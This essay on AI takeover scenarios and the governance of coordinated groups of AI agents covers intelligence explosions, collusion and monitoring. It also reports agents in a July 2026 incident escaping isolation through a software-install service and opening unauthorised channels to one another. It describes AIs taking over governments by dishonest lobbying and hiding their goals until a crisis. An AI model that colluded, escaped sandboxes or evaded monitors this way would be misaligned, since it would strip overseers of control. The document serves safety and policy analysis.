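Paul Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He argued that the company would take over the American government from within, by lobbying and less honest methods, rather than fight it, and that the company might already be run by its own AIs. A coordinated group of agents could inherit a lead that people had built in this way.

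### Other combinations of speed and numbers

Published accounts of AI takeover differ mainly in how suddenly AI improves, whether one AI or many end up in control, and what goals the AIs have. The first two factors give four combinations.

| | One AI ends up in control | Many AIs end up in control |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden progress | The classic intelligence explosion | Critch's "flash economy" |
| Gradual progress | Kokotajlo's leading project | Critch's production web, and two scenarios by Christiano |

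The flash economy scenario involves both a coordinated group of AIs and an intelligence explosion. Several AIs become superintelligent within a few months and divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves, each running part of the world's industry. People are delighted for the first year, but by the second they depend on the AIs too much to resist.

Christiano's scenarios are closer to the danger from ordinary agents. In one, AI systems learn to improve the figures that people judge them by, such as the number of reported crimes, and people slowly lose control of what really happens. In the other, many AI systems pick up goals in training that nobody intended, and want power to help them reach those goals. They behave well until a war, a disaster or a large cyberattack causes widespread confusion. Automated systems then fail one after another, and afterwards people can't get rid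 of the AIs. If the AIs had similar goals and cooperated well, they could reach this point sooner, when each was less capable, by pooling their resources.

Researchers also take scenarios other than the sudden, single-AI one seriously. In a survey published in 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked specialists in AI safety and governance to imagine that AI had caused human extinction or some other permanent disaster, and to say how it had probably happened. On average, they gave a 16% probability to the classic superintelligence scenario, 34% to Christiano's two scenarios together, and 26% to war and misuse. The survey predates today's AI agents, so opinions may have changed a lot.

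### How a group could improve itself

A group could become much more capable even if no member became any smarter. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI can improve AI: writing better code and designs, producing better data for training or reference, and dividing work better within a group. They call the last of these cooperative self-improvement and compare it with how human societies developed. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, no matter how many books he owned.

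Agents that specialise need less computing power for the same work. The group uses what it saves to run more agents, and a larger group has room for narrower specialists, which save more computing power. This loop goes further than adding agents alone, which helps less and less as communication takes up more of their effort.

Such a loop can keep going or die out. If each round of specialisation cuts the computing power needed for a job by 10%, the group can do 1.11 times as much work after one round and nearly three times as much after ten. But if the first round saves 10% and each later round saves half the percentage of the one before, the group's output never exceeds 1.23 times its original level. Today's agents gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation, so there is little sign of this loop yet.

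Self-improvement becomes explosive only if each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ability in theory becomes infinite after two years. In reality, the process would slow down before then, because AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to build better chips.

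Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company would need many years to train that many more people. But it could perhaps run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by stopping other work, or within weeks by installing more computers. A large group of ordinary agents might therefore keep an intelligence explosion going where human researchers could not.

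The two dangers also overlap in other ways. Sotala described how computers might improve faster than their software. If someone then found a good algorithm for general intelligence, there would already be enough hardware to run thousands or millions of AIs. A large group of AIs could then appear as suddenly as a superintelligence, without any self-improvement. An AI that had gained power gradually might also find a way to make itself much more capable, and it would start from a far stronger position than a new system in a laboratory.

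### Has self-improvement begun?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* defines "leading" as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and it did none of the work without them. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

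These figures measure who does the work, not how fast AI improves. Even if the 26% had taken no time, the other 74% would still have needed doing, so research would have gone at most 1.35 times as fast. AI help with the rest of the work could raise that limit. Anthropic also built the measure itself, from its own internal messages and documents. Still, Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it the clearest indication so far that AI can speed up the development of future models.

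In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

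These reports don't necessarily contradict each other. AI can take over a quarter of the work at one company while progress at another continues at its old pace, and things may have changed at DeepMind between October and November. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and DeepMind's measurement did not show an explosion under way. Better evidence of an explosion would be AI improving faster than spending on computers and staff can explain.

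Anthropic has also described a future in which AI fully improves itself, at a pace limited only by computing power. According to The Decoder, Anthropic warned that rare cases of misalignment could then build up, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The agents doing this AI research would be a large group of copies with access to the next model's training, so the same group could both start an intelligence explosion and decide what it produced.

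## What would make harm from coordinated groups less likely?

Developers could make harm less likely by testing agents in groups, limiting what groups can reach and how fast they can grow, and making someone legally responsible for what the agents do. Most of these measures are still proposals. Since August 2026, AI companies have tightened their security and given outside investigators more access, and American lawmakers have introduced several bills. But the new rules mostly deal with single agents, and measures that stop agents from coordinating also remove some of the benefits of coordination.

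### Testing agents in groups

A developer that tests agents one at a time won't see them collude, because collusion requires more than one agent. The software that raised German petrol prices would probably have looked harmless in a test with one petrol station.

Testing agents separately can also miss rare behaviour that spreads. Suppose one agent in 1,000 leaves a message for other agents when it gets stuck. If a developer tests 100 agents separately, there is about a 10% chance that any of them will do this, and even then the developer would see just a note that no other agent reads. If the developer then launches 10,000 agents on a shared network, about ten will leave messages, and any of those could start a group, just as the message board of July 2026 began with one request for help.

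A useful group test would compare the same agents with and without a way to communicate, as Anthropic did in its pricing game. Testers would also have to vary the number of agents, the mix of models and whether the agents' owners want the same thing. Some of the tasks should be impossible, since impossible tasks led many of the July agents to look for help.

Tomašev and colleagues want testers to attack whole groups of agents, partly with purpose-built AI systems, and to keep doing so after the groups are in use. If the testers found a weakness, overseers could halt the agents until developers had fixed it. The tests should include emergencies, because agents that normally behave well may not in a crisis. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, cites a simulated economy in which 31% of agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception.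 Ruan's foundation promotes its own system for governing agents, so Ruan has a reason to stress such failures.

Nobody can test every possible group of agents. Fifty kinds of agent can form 230,300 different groups of four, and ten agents may behave differently from 10,000. A test with 10,000 agents could cost millions of dollars. When a group includes agents from several companies, it isn't clear which company should pay for the test, or whether any of them has to run one.

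### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for a future economy in which AI agents trade with each other. They assume no single measure will be enough.

| Layer | Harm it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Collusion, chain reactions, and groups that grow too powerful | Agents become slower and less useful |
| Safety of each agent | Agents that attack others, obey attackers or can't be stopped | Developers must test and certify every agent |
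| Monitoring and oversight | Harm that the rules did not foresee | Staff, computing power and loss of privacy |
| Regulation | Harm to outsiders, and owners who avoid responsibility | Paperwork, and a great deal of power for the enforcers |

Market design means setting the rules under which agents deal with each other. The most basic rule would separate them from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure such as power grids. Agents would get outside information only through approved connections, and a person would check important actions, such as payments, before they took effect.

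A group of agents needs some access to outside systems to do useful work there, and each point of access is a possible way to escape. The July agents escaped through a service they needed for installing software. Axios reported in September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. People may also be too slow to check what agents do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. At one minute per action, one person working full-time would need about seven weeks to check them.

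Each agent would also have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Any agents it created would be linked to the same owner. This would help victims find out who is responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers. But attackers won't volunteer their identity, and the July agents used stolen passwords. The system would therefore work only if websites and companies turned away agents that couldn't identify themselves, which would make it harder for people to use agents anonymously for legitimate purposes.

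With identities in place, agents could build reputations. Those with good records would get access to more sensitive work, and would quickly lose it if they broke the rules. However, an owner could delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy, so the record would have to follow the owner or the model. One copy's offence would then count against thousands of others. That makes sense if their shared weights caused the offence, but not if one user's instructions did.

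Owners could also be required to put down a deposit before their agents do risky work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that an agent was malicious or negligent. If collusion earned $10,000, which the owner kept even when caught, and the overseer caught one case in five, the deposit would have to be more than $50,000 to make collusion unprofitable on average. Small companies might not be able to afford that. A deposit also works only by threatening the owner with a financial loss. The July agents were trying to get a better test score, so a deposit might have made OpenAI more careful but would probably not have deterred the agents.

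Automatic circuit breakers would slow down agents that suddenly became very active and, in an emergency, pause all nonessential work. They are meant to prevent chain reactions like the flash crash of 2010, but a false alarm could interrupt services people rely on. A small fee for each message would discourage agents from flooding a system with requests.

Limits on growth would stop a group from gaining power faster than people could respond. The designers would divide the market into sections with guarded connections between them. A group would lose access to extra computing power if it took too large a share, created new agents too quickly or suddenly became much better at difficult tasks. The limits would have to apply to whole groups, because if each agent could start one new agent an hour, a single agent could become more than a million in 20 hours without any of them breaking the rule.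 Some legitimate projects would need exemptions, since OpenAI's group of 10,000 agents might have triggered such limits while working on the Navier–Stokes problem.

The second layer would require every agent to resist manipulation, stay within its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and stop when an authorised person told it to. Stopping one agent may not be enough if it has already passed its work to others, so overseers would need a record of which agent delegated what. Safety checks use computing power and time, so agents that run them could lose business to agents that don't, unless customers would pay more for agents with a safety certificate.

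Independent overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene would monitor the agents, but they would need a lot of help from AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators in September that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If the monitors run on the same model as the agents, they may make the same mistakes.

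Regulation would make someone pay for the harm a group does, even if no single agent was fully responsible. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a court can already hold a company liable without working out each employee's share of the blame. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without proper controls. Insurance would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and the damage could be far more than any company could pay. Countries would also have to harmonise their rules so that dangerous groups couldn't move to wherever the rules were weakest.

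The four layers protect people well only if they fail for different reasons. Four layers that each missed one dangerous plan in ten would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated, but one in ten if they all missed the same plans. In July, OpenAI's isolation failed while its monitors were not running.

Much of the proposal also assumes that agents trade with each other on behalf of different owners. The July agents all belonged to one company and didn't trade with each other, so isolation and monitoring would have helped much more than deposits or insurance.

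### Would a mix of models be safer?

A group of different models is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere, but the gain is modest. By Begin and colleagues' figures, ten agents from different model families are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model.

A mix of models should also make collusion harder, because different models may not share the same aims or reach the same decision. Drexler recommends a mix for this reason. But it may not be enough, since pricing software can learn to keep prices high just from market data.

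Different models are also more likely to work against each other or misunderstand each other, like the two driving models that blocked an ambulance. Shared communication rules can prevent some of these conflicts and misunderstandings without requiring everyone to use the same model, although they would make it easier for agents to organise.

Whether a diversity of models makes people safer depends on how much harm one bad model can do. Suppose each developer's model has a 5% chance of a dangerous hidden flaw. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 5% chance that every agent has the flaw. If people use ten models equally and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one model is dangerous rises to about 40%, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the agents. The mix is safer if the unaffected agents can contain the damage, but more dangerous if a few agents could release a disease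 or shut down a power grid. Diversity is therefore most useful among agents that check a plan, where one honest objection can stop it, and least useful among agents that each have access to something dangerous.

### What competition law can and cannot do

Governments have dealt with price-fixing for more than a century. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, and many countries don't punish the first cartel member that confesses. Authorities can also block a merger that would make collusion easier, without having to show that anyone intends to collude.

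Similar rules could cover AI agents. Governments could bar rival companies' agents from exchanging private information, protect companies that report collusion by their own agents, and limit how much an important industry depends on a single model.

Existing law works well enough when people make the agreement and software only carries it out. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring with other sellers to fix prices. The sellers had agreed on prices themselves and used pricing software to keep to the deal.

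A price-fixing case fails when nobody can prove an agreement. A company that watches its rivals' prices and matches them, as Anthropic's agents did, is usually acting legally. Two sellers that use copies of one model might both charge a high price because the copies reason alike, and an investigator would find no message or meeting to show a court.

A law against charging the same price would punish sellers that compete hard as well as those that collude. The legal scholar Donald Turner also argued in 1962 that a court can hardly order a company to set its prices without considering what its rivals would do.

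Regulators can restrict the conditions that make collusion easy. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. The company accepted limits on its use of such data in a settlement the next year. This approach doesn't require proof that the landlords, or their software, agreed on anything.

Competition law is a poor guide to groups with one owner. American courts treat a company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as a single actor, which cannot conspire with itself. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's agents could not have formed a cartel with each other, however much written evidence of their cooperation they left. Competition law also relies heavily on fines after the event, which may deter a cartel that hopes to profit for years but come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

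### What companies and governments have done since August 2026

On 26 August, OpenAI announced that it was moving risky work to more isolated virtual computers and restricting internet access. It now requires AI monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. It also paused reinforcement learning for its latest models, and was still holding back its largest planned run when it made the announcement.

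OpenAI is also changing how it trains agents to treat each other. In new exercises, agents learn to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task even when other agents are persuasive. OpenAI will also reward agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. This last change may help most, because it addresses the reason the July agents started looking for each other. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate OpenAI's planned changes, so their report does not show whether the changes work.

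On 28 July, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against people's intentions, and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators should find out whether copies colluded, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which parts of their training encouraged the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take months.

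*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and usually leave out agents' written reasoning. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to analyse the root causes of serious incidents, but in 2025 the EU had not explained how.

Outside investigators have since gained more freedom at one company. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The employees can publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* five days later under older terms, which gave Anthropic the right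 to veto it. They say Anthropic removed nothing and did not change their conclusions.

These arrangements are voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House promising to accept independent auditors but still have a lot of control over what outsiders can examine. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator" and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable because companies could abandon it.

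Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) and IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describe a House bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* covers a Senate bill, and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* covers several bills from November.

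| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act (September) | Set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and company networks |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October) | Make operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents |
| AI INSIGHT Act (November) | Help federal agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit their access and shut them off |
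| ROOT CAUSE Act (November) | Create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI |

The AI Agent Accountability Act would cover attacks that a developer did not intend, like the one in July. A developer would be liable if it had reason to know that its agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This rule would be fairly easy to apply to a group with one owner, but much harder to apply if ten companies' agents caused damage together and each company had taken reasonable precautions with its own agents. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argued in December that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

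The board proposed in the ROOT CAUSE Act would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face liability because of its findings, which might make companies more willing to talk to it. The board that investigates American air crashes has no regulatory power either, yet regulators follow many of its recommendations. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that the proposal came during a series of technology outages, which such a board could help to explain.

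It is unclear whether any of these bills will become law. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what the party would do about AI, and that states might act sooner. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

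The Trump administration took one firmer step in October, when it told AI companies to notify anyone affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip about a murder and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

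Other governments have mostly applied or extended rules for individual agents and the companies that use them. Four British regulators said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use, according to Poultney's *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (2026). The regulators also expect companies to recheck a personal agent's compliance with the law when its abilities change, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). China's new rules for autonomous agents vary with the level of risk, according to Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2026).

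### Coordination is also useful

The main difficulty is that agents' ability to work together makes groups both useful and dangerous. OpenAI still trains agents to work together, although it blames this training for their unauthorised communication. Its solution is to let agents communicate about a shared task but stop them from finding their own channels to agents with other tasks. A complete ban on communication would have prevented both the message board and the work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

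People may also need groups of agents to govern AI. Only AI systems can read millions of messages as fast as other agents write them. Wijk and colleagues relied on agents to analyse the July transcripts. Groups could also find security flaws before attackers do, watch thousands of sellers for signs of collusion, or check whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group may be easier to govern than one very capable AI, because people can set rules for how agents deal with each other but can't easily see what happens inside a single system. That advantage disappears if the agents communicate through a channel that nobody monitors.

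A group that supervises other agents would itself need broad access and good coordination. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central systems for enforcing the rules and use them as a weapon. Splitting the work between separate overseers would reduce this risk, but they might miss a plan if each saw only part of it.

An AI company that limits its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The companies could agree on common limits, but competition law may prevent this, and Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the AI Agent Accountability Act, firmly opposes exempting them. If governments set the same limits for every company, the companies wouldn't need an agreement.
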